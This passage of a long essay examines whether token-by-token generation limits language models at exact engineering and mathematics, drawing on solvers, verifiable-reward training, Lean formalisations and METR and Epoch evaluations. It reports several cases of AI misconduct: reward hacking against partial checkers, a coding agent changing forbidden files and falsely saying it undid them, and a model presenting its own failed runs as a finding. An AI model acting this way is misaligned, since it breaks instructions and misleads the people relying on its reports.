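- a + 3 ≤ c or c + 1 ≤ a
- b + 2 ≤ c or c + 1 ≤ b

The last two lines keep C from overlapping with the other jobs. The work fills all six hours, so only the order can vary. C would miss its deadline if it ran last, or if it ran between A and B, from 12:00 to 13:00. The solver returns the only valid schedule, with C at 9:00, A at 10:00 and B at 13:00. If the machine were available only until 14:00, a solver that searches exhaustively would prove that no schedule exists, which repeated guessing can't do.

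Solvers can also use very little compute. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved all the standard Blocksworld problems that Valmeekam and colleagues gave to o1-preview. It took 0.12 seconds per problem on a personal computer, while o1-preview took 40 seconds and made some mistakes.

Translation does not always save time. In *SokoBench* (2026), reasoning models wrote formal descriptions of Sokoban puzzles, a parser checked that the descriptions were well formed, and a conventional planner solved them. This was considerably slower than letting the models reason alone.

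Kambhampati and colleagues object that using models only as translators wastes much of the models' knowledge and limits users to problems that a solver's language can express and its search can handle. Critics are easier to combine, since a budget checker and a timetable checker can examine the same plan without sharing a formal language. Kambhampati and colleagues concede that a suitable solver, where one exists, can be orders of magnitude more efficient than their loop of proposing and checking.

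### Blocking invalid tokens

Constrained decoding applies a rule while the model is writing. Before each choice, a program identifies the tokens that would make a valid output impossible and sets their probabilities to zero. It then scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one:

P_masked(token | text so far) = P(token | text so far) / total probability of the allowed tokens

Masking with a grammar can guarantee that a finished file has valid syntax, but it can also change which valid output the model produces. The exact look-ahead formula in the previous section multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the text will end up valid. Masking replaces that chance with 1 if any valid ending exists and 0 if none does.

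In the example of four digits that must sum to 20, the mask correctly blocks 0 after a first digit of 1. But it then gives every digit from 1 to 9 the same probability, 11%. The correct probabilities are about 4% for 2 and 20% for 9.

*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and Li, 2025) shows how this can produce a wrong program. A user of version 2.0 of the machine-learning library PyTorch wants a function that computes the rank of a matrix. The model's first choice, `matrix_rank`, has a probability of 57.44% but no longer exists in that version. Its second choice, `linalg.matrix_rank`, is correct and has a probability of 19.21%. `matrix_power`, which performs a different calculation, has a probability of only 0.20%.

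The mask works on tokens, so it can't reject `matrix_rank` immediately. It has to allow "matrix" as the first token, because `matrix_power` is a valid name, and the model chooses that token with a probability of 60.46%. After the underscore, "rank" has a probability of 99.59%, but the mask blocks it, so the model usually completes the name with "power". Masking therefore raises the probability of `matrix_power`, which runs but computes the wrong thing, from 0.20% to 57.70%, while the probability of the correct function stays at about 20%.

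AdapTrack fixes this by going back to earlier tokens. When "rank" turns out to be invalid, it recalculates the probability that the name should have started with "matrix", which drops from 60.46% to 0.55%. It then keeps "matrix" about 0.9% of the time and otherwise picks another first token, which can lead to `linalg.matrix_rank`. AdapTrack was up to 361% more accurate than ordinary masking on an artificial test full of renamed functions, and up to 39% more accurate on real code using the same functions. On two general programming tests, the largest gains were 8% and 6%, so the distortion seems to matter most when the model's most probable answer is invalid.

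*TreeCoder* (Princis, Sharma and David, 2026) generalises the idea by treating code generation as a search through a tree of partial programs. A branch ends when it violates a constraint, and some of the search methods can return to an earlier branch. The constraints can cover syntax, style and the results of running the code. TreeCoder improved accuracy across several small open models. But a check that needs the complete program can't guide the program's first tokens, so for such checks the method amounts to generate and test.

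### A correct answer to the wrong problem

A solver guarantees only that its answer satisfies the constraints it was given. In the workshop example, a model could easily translate "C must be finished by noon" as c ≤ 12, which requires only that C start by noon. The solver could then schedule A at 9:00, C at 12:00 and B at 13:00. This schedule satisfies every formal constraint, but C finishes an hour late.

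*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, calls this "silent mistranslation" and the result a "confidently wrong certificate". A parser would not catch the mistake, because c ≤ 12 is valid syntax. Proof checkers have the same limitation. *VeriLogic* (2026), which uses models to translate statements into the proof language Lean, notes that checking a proof does not establish that the translated premises match the original text.

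One reply is that people can write or check the parts that many problems share. In *SokoBench*, the models described individual puzzles, but people had written and verified the rules of the game. This removes one source of error, and the human work can be reused for many puzzles. The approach helps less with a one-off machine part, where most of the requirements are new.

Another reply is to test the solver's answer against the original request with a separately written checker. A short program that adds C's duration to its starting time would catch the late finish. The protection is weaker if the same model writes both the constraints and the checker, since it can misread the request the same way twice. *Grading the Graders* (2026) argues that language models often remove the traditional separation in program verification, where a person writes the specification and a verifier tests the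 program against it. Gundawar and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo could write critics that, after minor corrections, worked as well as existing ones. But someone starting a new engineering project may not have existing critics to compare against, as they did.

### Requirements that no checker covers

Some requirements are hard to turn into a formal test. Kambhampati and colleagues answer that no single critic needs to cover every requirement. They compare their loop to NASA mission planning, where people and programs each check a plan from their own perspective and can report only that they have no objection. Models can act as critics for style or users' preferences, but the guarantee covers only requirements that have sound critics.

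In engineering, the guarantee therefore depends on both the list of requirements and the quality of each test. No critic checks a requirement that is missing from the specification, and a loop that used the GE contest's simulation as its critic would have passed the bracket that later broke.

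## The view that checkable tasks are the ones models learn best

Kambhampati's group uses checkers mainly to reject bad answers from a finished model. A checker can also help during training, by showing which of the model's own attempts succeeded. Researchers who stress this role expect, contrary to the popular claim, that models will do best on tasks with exact requirements, provided a program can test whether an answer meets them. Developers can use such a test, which is rarely available for essays, to train a model, and an agent can use it to decide when to stop working.

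### Easier to check than to do

The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, points out that many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A Sudoku, for example, takes a while to solve but only a moment to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers, however, takes about as much work as adding them. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Wei's examples include writing an essay, because verifying every statement in it can take longer than writing it.

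Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five conditions that make training easier:

- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many checks can run at the same time.
- The result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions from better to worse.

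People can make a task easier to grade by preparing the check in advance, such as an answer key for a mathematics problem or good tests for a programming problem. *rethinking verifiability* distinguishes tests that come with a coding task, which are still available when a model does the job, from answer keys, which exist only for practice problems. An answer key can therefore help train a model, but the model can't use it to decide when to stop working on a new problem.

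As evidence for the law, Wei observes that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that most of them are easy to verify. But he also notes that hard-to-verify benchmarks rarely become popular, which weakens this evidence. Hard constraints also fail his last condition, which requires a graded score. He argues that averaging pass-or-fail results over many examples provides one, but the average stays at zero until some attempts pass.

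Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument in a November 2025 essay quoted in Willison (2025). He writes that a model can practise a task only if it can start again, make many attempts efficiently, and have each one scored automatically. He expects fast progress in mathematics and code, and slower progress in creative work and tasks that need real-world context. In a 2026 interview, he added that progress also depends on how much attention a task receives in training. Models can remain weak at a checkable task if developers never train them on it, so poor results in a specialised branch of engineering would not by themselves be evidence against next-token prediction.

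### Training on checked attempts

The method behind this view is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In its most common form, it works like this:

1. The model receives a problem and writes a group of attempts, each with working and a final answer.
2. A program checks each answer and scores it 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.
3. The training algorithm compares each score with the average for the group.
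4. It adjusts the network to make the tokens of above-average attempts more likely and those of below-average attempts less likely.
5. The process repeats with other problems.

*Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) gives the formula for the comparison, where rᵢ is the score of attempt i and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores + ε)

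If two of eight attempts pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Every token in an attempt receives the same advantage, so the formula does not identify which step went wrong.

DeepSeek-R1, an early open reasoning model, learned from two such scores, one for a correct answer and one for using the required format. According to *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026), nobody graded the reasoning itself, yet the model developed habits such as checking its own work.

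For essays and general helpfulness, developers usually have to train a second network on human preferences to predict how good an answer is. *What Broke & Why* (2026) compares this kind of reward with a score from a program. A program gives the same answer the same score every time and needs almost no computation. A learned judge only approximates quality, and training can push a model towards answers that exploit its mistakes. A model can exploit a program in a similar way if the program tests only some of the requirements.

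### When no attempt passes

If every attempt in a group fails, all the scores equal the average, every advantage is zero, and the network learns nothing from the problem. This is likely when a task has many requirements. Suppose an output must meet ten independent requirements, and a model meets each half the time. The chance of meeting all ten is 0.5¹⁰, or one in 1,024. With 16 attempts per problem, only about 1.6% of groups contain a success. The average attempt meets five requirements but gets the same reward as one that meets none. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that rewards are especially sparse when a model has had no exposure to a domain or its style of reasoning.

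Partial credit is one remedy. If the score is the share of requirements met, an attempt that meets seven of the ten beats the average, and nearly every group provides a signal. But partial credit also rewards outputs that fail. With coupled constraints, a model may settle on designs that meet nine requirements and always break the tenth, because fixing the tenth would first mean breaking two others. A bonus for meeting all ten doesn't help until some attempts meet them all.

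*Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) proposes another graded score, which uses the model itself to measure how well an answer agrees with a reference answer. This suits questions with one right answer that can be worded in several ways, but it is less suited to designing a bracket, since a good design may look nothing like the reference.

Developers can also keep the strict score and start with easier problems. With three requirements instead of ten, one attempt in eight passes, and 88% of groups of 16 contain a success. Suppose practice raises the success rate to 80% per requirement, including the seven left out so far. The model can then move on to all ten, where about one attempt in nine will pass and 84% of groups will contain a success.

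Training can also reward parts of the work. *STRIDE* (2026) describes methods that strengthen the training signal on tokens where a model sets out its plan, and others that reward the model for correcting a first solution. If a job divides into pieces with their own tests, each piece can earn its own reward. A model with a 50% chance of passing each of ten separate tests will regularly earn some of those rewards.

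### New ability or more consistency

Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or only makes it more likely to use those it has. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared trained models with the base models they started from, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. It counted a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts was correct. Trained models did better when k was small, but base models did better when k was large. The base models could also already produce the reasoning text that the trained models wrote.

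Both results can be true. For example, a base model might solve each of 100 problems on 5% of attempts, and training might turn it into a model that always solves 60 of them and never solves the other 40. With one attempt per problem, the base model would solve about 5 and the trained model 60. With a hundred attempts per problem, the base model would solve about 99, and the trained model would still solve 60.

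*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues instead that training with a curriculum can extend reasoning beyond that of the base model. The 2025 study did find that distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, adds new patterns of reasoning. AI has since produced new mathematics, including work on the Riemann hypothesis, but these results don't show which stage of training supplied the ability.

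For an engineer who will build one design, going from 5% to 60% on the first attempt is a large gain, whatever the cause. The drawback is in the 40 problems where the trained model no longer tries approaches that used to work occasionally. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes how this training can concentrate a model's probability on single outputs. It also points out that the reward encourages guessing, because a wrong answer and an admission of uncertainty both score zero. One variant of the method asks the model for a confidence estimate along with its answer.

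### A ceiling set by the prompt

Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, reaches a similar ranking of tasks by a different route. This is the working paper, No. 740 of the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, that treats errors as permanent. Its main quantity is a reliability ceiling:

R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y) = 1 − H(Y|X) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the correct output before seeing the prompt, H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards, and I(X;Y) is the difference between them. If eight outputs are equally likely before the prompt, the uncertainty is 3 bits. If the prompt narrows them to two equally likely outputs, 1 bit remains. The prompt has supplied 2 of the 3 bits, so the ceiling is 2/3. No model can exceed this ceiling, because a model receives only the prompt, and processing the prompt can't add information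 about the correct output.

Majumdar assigns a ceiling of 1 to formal proofs, arithmetic and fully specified code. Code with an ambiguous specification has a lower ceiling, but supplying the missing information could raise it to 1. On this account, creative writing always stays below 1 because its quality depends on tastes that have no fixed value.

These results rest on several assumptions. For proofs and code, Majumdar assumes that the problem statement fully specifies the answer. He also treats all programs that pass the same tests as one output, because otherwise the choice of variable names would lower the ceiling. A separate result, about how reliability falls as an output grows, assumes that outputs with similar beginnings have similar continuations.

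The high ceiling for code therefore comes largely from assuming a complete specification, which many engineering projects lack. The ceiling also accounts for information but not computation. As Majumdar acknowledges, a problem statement can determine an answer that no computer could find in a reasonable time. The low ceiling for fiction means that the prompt doesn't determine which story is wanted, which may not matter to a reader who would enjoy many different stories.

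Majumdar also argues that errors spread less in code than in poetry because a token of code depends mostly on nearby tokens, and that checks along the way can therefore catch errors early. This is the reverse of the popular claim, but the supporting measurements cover stretches of only 32 tokens, which are too short to show how a wall thickness at the top of a file affects a part's mass and strength hundreds of lines later.

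### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Computer-checked mathematics is the best evidence for the optimistic view, because a single invalid step makes a proof invalid. In the proof language Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step. Anthropic reports that in August 2026 dozens of agents running its model Claude wrote the first complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. It took 11 days and about 13 million lines of code.

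The agents followed a published version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof, used Lean's main mathematical library, Mathlib, and adapted 106 files from earlier projects. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, during the run people wrote the one-line statement of the goal and otherwise only commented now and then on priorities or offered encouragement.

The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a Columbia University platform. DAPLab (2026), the lab that built it, describes it as a tree of statements linked by Lean proofs. An agent could prove a statement by assuming simpler ones, which then became tasks for other agents. Agents usually reviewed a statement before anyone tried to prove it. On the last morning, one reviewer approved a false lemma,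 and another agent found a counterexample by calculating a case that the reviewer had only reasoned about.

The final proof uses 29,511 theorems. If a model wrote that many without a checker and got each one right 99.9% of the time, the chance that all were right would be 0.999²⁹⁵¹¹, or less than one in six trillion. With a checker, agents can retry each theorem until Lean accepts it. If one attempt in ten succeeds, the whole job takes about 295,000 attempts. A failed attempt then only adds to the work, as long as somebody can divide the job into true statements of manageable size.

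Prove2Me checks each proof only against the statements it relies on, so Anthropic's team still had to check the proof as a whole. They recompiled all the theorems as a single project, whose build would fail if it contained a gap or an extra axiom. An outside tool confirmed that the theorem was the intended one and rechecked the proof with the kernel. A second, independently written kernel also accepted it.

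These checks guard against different failures. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) advises readers to test AI-written Lean code before relying on it, and notes that Lean once had a bug that undermined its guarantee. The post also discusses OpenAI's October release of 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of which came with Lean code. The three papers since retracted, all because of one sign error, had no Lean code.

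### The classification of finite simple groups

Axiom Math, a company that builds AI for mathematics, worked on a longer proof, the classification of finite simple groups. The classification lists the building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Microsoft's *Theorem Proof Gains Acclaim* recounts how people needed more than six years to formalise one early part of it, the Feit–Thompson theorem. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of agents formalised the whole proof in 24 days, in about 43.1 million lines of Lean.

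People guided this project more than they did the Fermat project. Engineers and mathematicians directed the agents and gave them an initial blueprint with 108 milestones, drawn from the published literature. The project page, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors.

The strict checking exposed mistakes that decades of human reading had missed or left uncorrected. Most were small, but Axiom counts 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which is true but whose published proof was wrong, as Cook explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026). The team had to find a different proof and proved a new result along the way. It did so with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, according to *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), an article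 on the Chinese technology news site 虎嗅网.

Both projects are strong evidence that a model producing one token at a time can do long, exact work. They are weaker evidence about whether it can design something new, because each project started from a detailed human proof. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a human effort to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, said that we learn nothing about mathematics from Claude's result but a great deal about formalisation, as The Next Web reports in *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

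### Work without a complete checker

A proved lemma stays proved whatever else changes in the project. But the requirements on a machine's parts are usually coupled, so after each change an engineer has to rerun tests that a part had already passed. Agents can still divide the work, but they need fixed agreements about how the pieces fit together and a test of the whole at the end. Software is closer to mathematics because a program can rerun thousands of tests after every change.

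Wei's conditions also fit some kinds of engineering better than others. A disposable copy of a backend service can run, fail, and restart within seconds. A simulation can score many bracket designs cheaply, but a physical test is far too slow and expensive to repeat for every attempt in training. A model trained against the simulation learns to score well in it, even where the simulation is wrong.

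The Fermat proof also suggests what happens to qualities that no checker enforces. In an assessment published by Anthropic, Claude said its own proof could not be read as mathematics and was too specialised for general use. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeated a statement from another file word for word. Updating Lean and Mathlib meant changing 26% of the main proof files. None of this stopped Lean from accepting the proof, but it would be a problem for a team that had to maintain the code.

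Such weaknesses may reflect the project's requirements rather than a limit on what agents can do. In November 2026 Axiom released a Lean version of the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,500 pages on algebraic geometry. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* presents it as a single library whose definitions and theorems other people and agents can import into new proofs.

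## The view that stating and checking the requirements is the hard part

One of the 13 parts that Rodrigues and colleagues set is an L-shaped bracket. The specification calls for a base of 60 × 40 mm and a vertical wall 8 mm thick. The bracket is 40 mm deep if the wall stands on the base and 48 mm deep if it stands behind the base. The automatic grader accepted only 40 mm. Rodrigues and colleagues defend that reading because engineers usually measure the legs of an angle bracket over their full length, and because the specification gives the other leg an "overall height". A practising mechanical engineer on the team, who had written neither the specification nor the grader, read the depth as 48 mm.

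The engineer judged 81 finished parts without seeing the grader's verdicts and disagreed with the grader on 14, ten of which were L-brackets. The disagreement affects the study's count of silent failures, which are outputs that look valid and that the model marks as finished, but that fail at least one requirement. L-brackets made up 13 of the 31 silent failures, and the engineer would have accepted nine of those 13.

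Some engineers think this is the usual situation. They attribute models' failures at real engineering less to the number of requirements than to people leaving some out, wording others ambiguously, and testing only part of the list. A human contractor given the same specification could also build the wrong bracket, so this kind of failure is not evidence against next-token prediction.

### What a request leaves out

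Livshits argues in *The Specification Spectrum* that a model given a short request has to guess what the developer wants. He adds that programmers have always worked with incomplete descriptions themselves, since they use other people's code after reading a few lines of documentation and guess how the rest of it behaves.

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a developer who asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set up cloud infrastructure for a development dataset. The agent chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month without warning about the cost. Six months later the developer received a $2,400 bill for a setup that should have cost about $30. Most developers would take it for granted that a small test system should be cheap. But a careful contractor would have checked the size of the data and asked about the budget, and the agent did neither.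 Finding out what the client forgot to mention is part of an engineer's job, so an incomplete request does not fully excuse the model.

Sometimes a requirement is written down somewhere other than in the request. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a test of 91 tasks in which the best model, Claude Fable 5, fully solved only 3%. Weaker models overlooked files or produced unusable results. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that they could have found only by combining several sources. In these cases the specification was complete, but the models didn't read all of it properly.

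One remedy is to state all the requirements in formal logic and have the model prove that its program satisfies them. Livshits objects that for a messy real-world application, a complete formal specification is often longer and harder to write than the application. The proof also covers only the formalised core, which still has to exchange data with databases, caches and outside libraries. He adds that verified software has so far taken a lot of manual work. The Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem suggests that agents can take over much of that work, but its specification was a single line.

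### What a test leaves out

A test may capture only part of a requirement. Livshits warns that if the developer and the model both forget a case, such as an empty list, the tests will pass even though the program is broken. He recommends property-based testing, in which a tool generates thousands of inputs and checks that the program follows a general rule, instead of checking for a few fixed answers.

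His example is a function that sorts numbers, and the rule is that no number in the output may be larger than the next one. A function that returns an empty list for every input also satisfies this rule, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The test therefore needs a second rule that the output must contain the same numbers as the input. The fixed examples that Livshits starts from would have caught the faulty function, so it helps to run both kinds of test.

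Livshits also recommends stricter type systems, which let a compiler reject programs that break certain rules. For example, a type can require one matrix to have as many columns as the matrix it multiplies has rows. But the compiler will still accept a program that multiplies the wrong two matrices if their sizes match.

Rodrigues and colleagues found gaps in their own grader. They added checks, such as one for the depth of each hole, and regraded 519 attempts. Eighteen attempts went from pass to fail, and none went from fail to pass. In one of the eighteen, the four holes went only 5 mm into a plate 8 mm thick. The original grader had missed 17 of the 48 silent failures in this collection, or 35%.

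Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* points out that programmers on open-source projects often write tests to confirm one specific change. A correct solution that works differently can fail such a test, so a test score can be too low as well as too high.

### Tests compared with expert acceptance

METR, which evaluates AI models, has compared test results with people's judgments of the same code. For its *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks that had each taken the programmers of two large open-source projects between 20 minutes and four hours. The agent could not see the programmers' tests, and its code passed them 38% of the time.

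METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions, and none was ready to merge into the project. Four had passed every test, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one had a fault in its core function. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish each of these four, about a third of the time the original programmers spent on an average task.

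In a larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the reviewers were maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects that scores solutions with automatic tests. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes written by five models and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. METR did not tell them which changes came from AI. They accepted 68% of the human-written changes.

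METR divided the models' acceptance rates by that 68% to allow for how strict the reviewers were. After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was still 24 percentage points below the test score on average, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. They rejected some changes over style or the project's conventions. They rejected others because the change did not fix the reported problem or broke something else, even though it had passed the tests.

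METR also estimated the length of task, measured in human working time, that each model could complete with a 50% success rate. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and 8 minutes when it meant maintainer approval. For GPT-5, the figures were 39 minutes and 2 minutes, and maintainers objected to the quality of its code more often. These estimates are rough because the benchmark's tasks vary little in length.

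The models were at a disadvantage because each had one attempt and no feedback, while programmers usually revise a change after review. METR expects that better prompting would fix many of the problems, and the newest model in the study dates from 2025. The review was lenient in one respect, since METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests. The maintainers also rejected nearly a third of the changes their own projects had once merged. An expert's acceptance is therefore not a hard constraint in the way a hole's diameter is, and part of the gap comes from reviewers applying their standards unevenly.

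### Optimising for a partial checker

Suppose a design has ten requirements and the checker tests eight of them. A model meets each requirement 90% of the time, independently of the others. Its chance of passing the checker is 0.9⁸, or 43%, and its chance of meeting all ten requirements is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Training against the checker then raises success on each tested requirement to 99%. What this does for the customer depends on the two requirements that nobody tests:

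| | Each tested requirement | Each untested requirement | Passes the checker | Meets all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 90% | 43% | 35% |
| After training, untested requirements unaffected | 99% | 90% | 92% | 75% |
| After training, untested requirements neglected | 99% | 60% | 92% | 33% |

If training doesn't change how often the model meets the untested requirements, real success more than doubles, although the gap between the score and real success also grows. If the model meets them less often after training, its score rises just as much but real success falls slightly. The second case is likely when the requirements are coupled. For example, a model rewarded for light, strong brackets may learn to make the walls thinner when no test checks whether a workshop can machine them.

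Retrying against the same checker is less harmful, but it does not make an accepted design more likely to meet the untested requirements. In the example, before training, each accepted design has a 0.9², or 81%, chance of meeting both untested requirements, however many tries the agent makes.

METR warned in 2025 that optimizing models for automatic scores might encourage them to exploit the scoring, and that their usefulness might improve less than the scores suggest. METR excluded several of its own runs because the agent had found the original programmer's solution on GitHub.

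It is unclear whether the gap is growing in practice. In METR's 2026 study, test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR counted only models that led the field when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend.

### Work that people judge as a whole

Epoch AI, a research organisation, gave models tasks from its own work and graded the results by the standards it sets for employees. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks in areas such as graphic design, data tools and research planning (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received about as much context as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

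*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models met 65% of the items on Epoch's grading lists, but that every output would have been rejected or sent back if a person had submitted it. Models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgment. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing, which few managers would think to forbid in a written request.

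In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* on a test that included newer models. None of the six models met the staff standard, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. The share of grading items met is a form of per-requirement success, while the staff standard is closer to joint success, so a model could get a score like October's 65% without producing any acceptable work. The result also depends on which tasks Epoch chose. Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try.

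The Remote Labor Index is more encouraging. It consists of real freelance projects, including computer-aided design, architecture, animation and web apps. As the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains, human evaluators compare each AI result with a paid professional's work. The score is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good. The index has no automatic checker for a model to exploit, though a model could still benefit from flaws the evaluators overlook.

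When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in July 2026, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. Better harnesses may account for some of the increase. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the July agents had more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours of computing time per project. A second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would, and the first then revised it.

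This progress counts against a strong version of the view, in which unstated requirements set a lasting limit on what models can do. Clients rarely write down everything they want, yet within about a year models became much better at matching a professional's work. Claude Fable 5.2 still fell short of the professional on nearly three projects in five.

### Failures when the requirement is clear

Models also break requirements that are hard to misread. Al Hasan and Biswas screened 16,586 problem reports about AI coding tools and confirmed 547 safety failures, with violated constraints among the most common kinds. In one case, a developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add new code without modifying any existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. The agent then falsely said that it had undone the change. These reports can't be used to estimate how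 often agents ignore instructions, because people file them only when something goes wrong.

On the mechanical parts, excluding the ambiguous L-bracket, models working without feedback produced silent failures in 16 of 144 attempts, or 11.1%. The engineer would have accepted two of the 16, which lowers the rate to 9.7%. Few of the failures were near misses. Of the 22 silent failures these models produced across all 13 parts, only 2 would have passed with every tolerance doubled.

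Specification gaps therefore explain some of the failures but not all. The popular claim is still right that an engineer can't assume a finished-looking output is correct. It is also right that engineering differs from prose, but the way models generate text need not be the reason. If a model fills a gap in the request incorrectly, a reader may still like the resulting essay, but a bracket that is 8 mm too deep may not fit.

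A list of failed projects is not enough to show that next-token prediction caused the failures. A failure supports that explanation only if the requirement was clear and the checker was correct, as in a backend service with a complete specification and a sound test for every rule.

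## How good is open-ended generation?

The popular claim is that models succeed when many different outputs would be acceptable and fail at exact work. Most of the argument is about the failure, and people tend to take the success for granted. If models do succeed at open-ended tasks, it may be because they write well, or because readers are lenient about stories, where no single mistake ruins the result.

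Lenient scoring alone could produce the whole contrast. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a story and a machine part each have twenty independent requirements, and the model meets each requirement 95% of the time. A reader who goes by the overall impression gets a story that is 95% right, while an inspector who rejects a part for any fault rejects 64% of the parts.

Blind comparisons with human writing help separate the two explanations, because a lenient reader forgives human authors too. If the model's writing is worse, leniency can bring the result close to a tie, but it gives readers no reason to prefer the model's writing.

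### Blind comparisons with human writers

General readers often prefer the model's stories, usually by a small margin. For *Bot or not*, Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University told people, sometimes falsely, that a story was written by a person or by an AI. The 1,682 readers rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026). About 900 other people tried to guess who had written each story and did no better than chance. Those who said they knew a lot about AI guessed somewhat better, but those who said they knew a lot about fiction did not.

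Other tests came out close to even. Malecki, Messingschlager and Winkler compared stories by ChatGPT with stories by 100 students. Their 380 readers found the two sets equally novel and entertaining but felt less transported into the AI stories. The human judges in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) saw a significant difference on only two of 11 dimensions, authenticity and elaboration, and both favoured the AI. Farrell's *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?* (2026) found a slight preference for ChatGPT-4o over the novelist Alberto Moravia, though the study had 20 readers and used one Moravia story.

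*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compares models with 28 writers from leading American graduate writing programmes, a more demanding standard than students. The writers and three models from 2024 produced excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 celebrated authors. The same writers and 516 general readers then chose between a human and an AI excerpt without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. In a second round, the team fine-tuned ChatGPT for each of 30 authors by training it further on that author's complete works.

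| Share of comparisons in which readers judged the AI excerpt better written | Prompted models | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| General readers | about 57% | 70% |
| Trained writers | about 27% | 58% |

The figures for prompted models follow from the study's odds ratios. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) report a similar reversal. Experts preferred the human text in 82.7% of cases before fine-tuning and the AI text in 62% afterwards.

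For prompted models, the results give the leniency explanation some support, since trained writers rejected text that general readers liked. The general readers also hardly agreed with one another about writing quality. They scored 0.08 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, while the trained writers scored 0.41. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) reports a similar divide in five collections of ratings covering 1,471 stories. One group, mostly non-experts, cared about readability and rich language, while the other, mostly experts, cared more about how a theme develops and how the rhetoric varies.

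Leniency does not explain why the trained writers came to prefer the fine-tuned model. That model still wrote one token at a time, so token-by-token generation can't have been what they disliked about the prompted text. Clichés were part of the problem. Before fine-tuning, cliché density accounted for about 16% of the link between a detector flagging text as AI and the trained writers rejecting it, but afterwards it accounted for almost none.

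But a 450-word excerpt is too short to need much of a plot, and readers who compare two excerpts can't tell how many other people would receive nearly the same excerpt.

### The same answer for everyone

To measure repetition, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models the same 100 open-ended requests, repeating each request 50 times per model. They used a program to convert each response into numbers representing its meaning and score how similar the responses were, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Different models also gave similar responses, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

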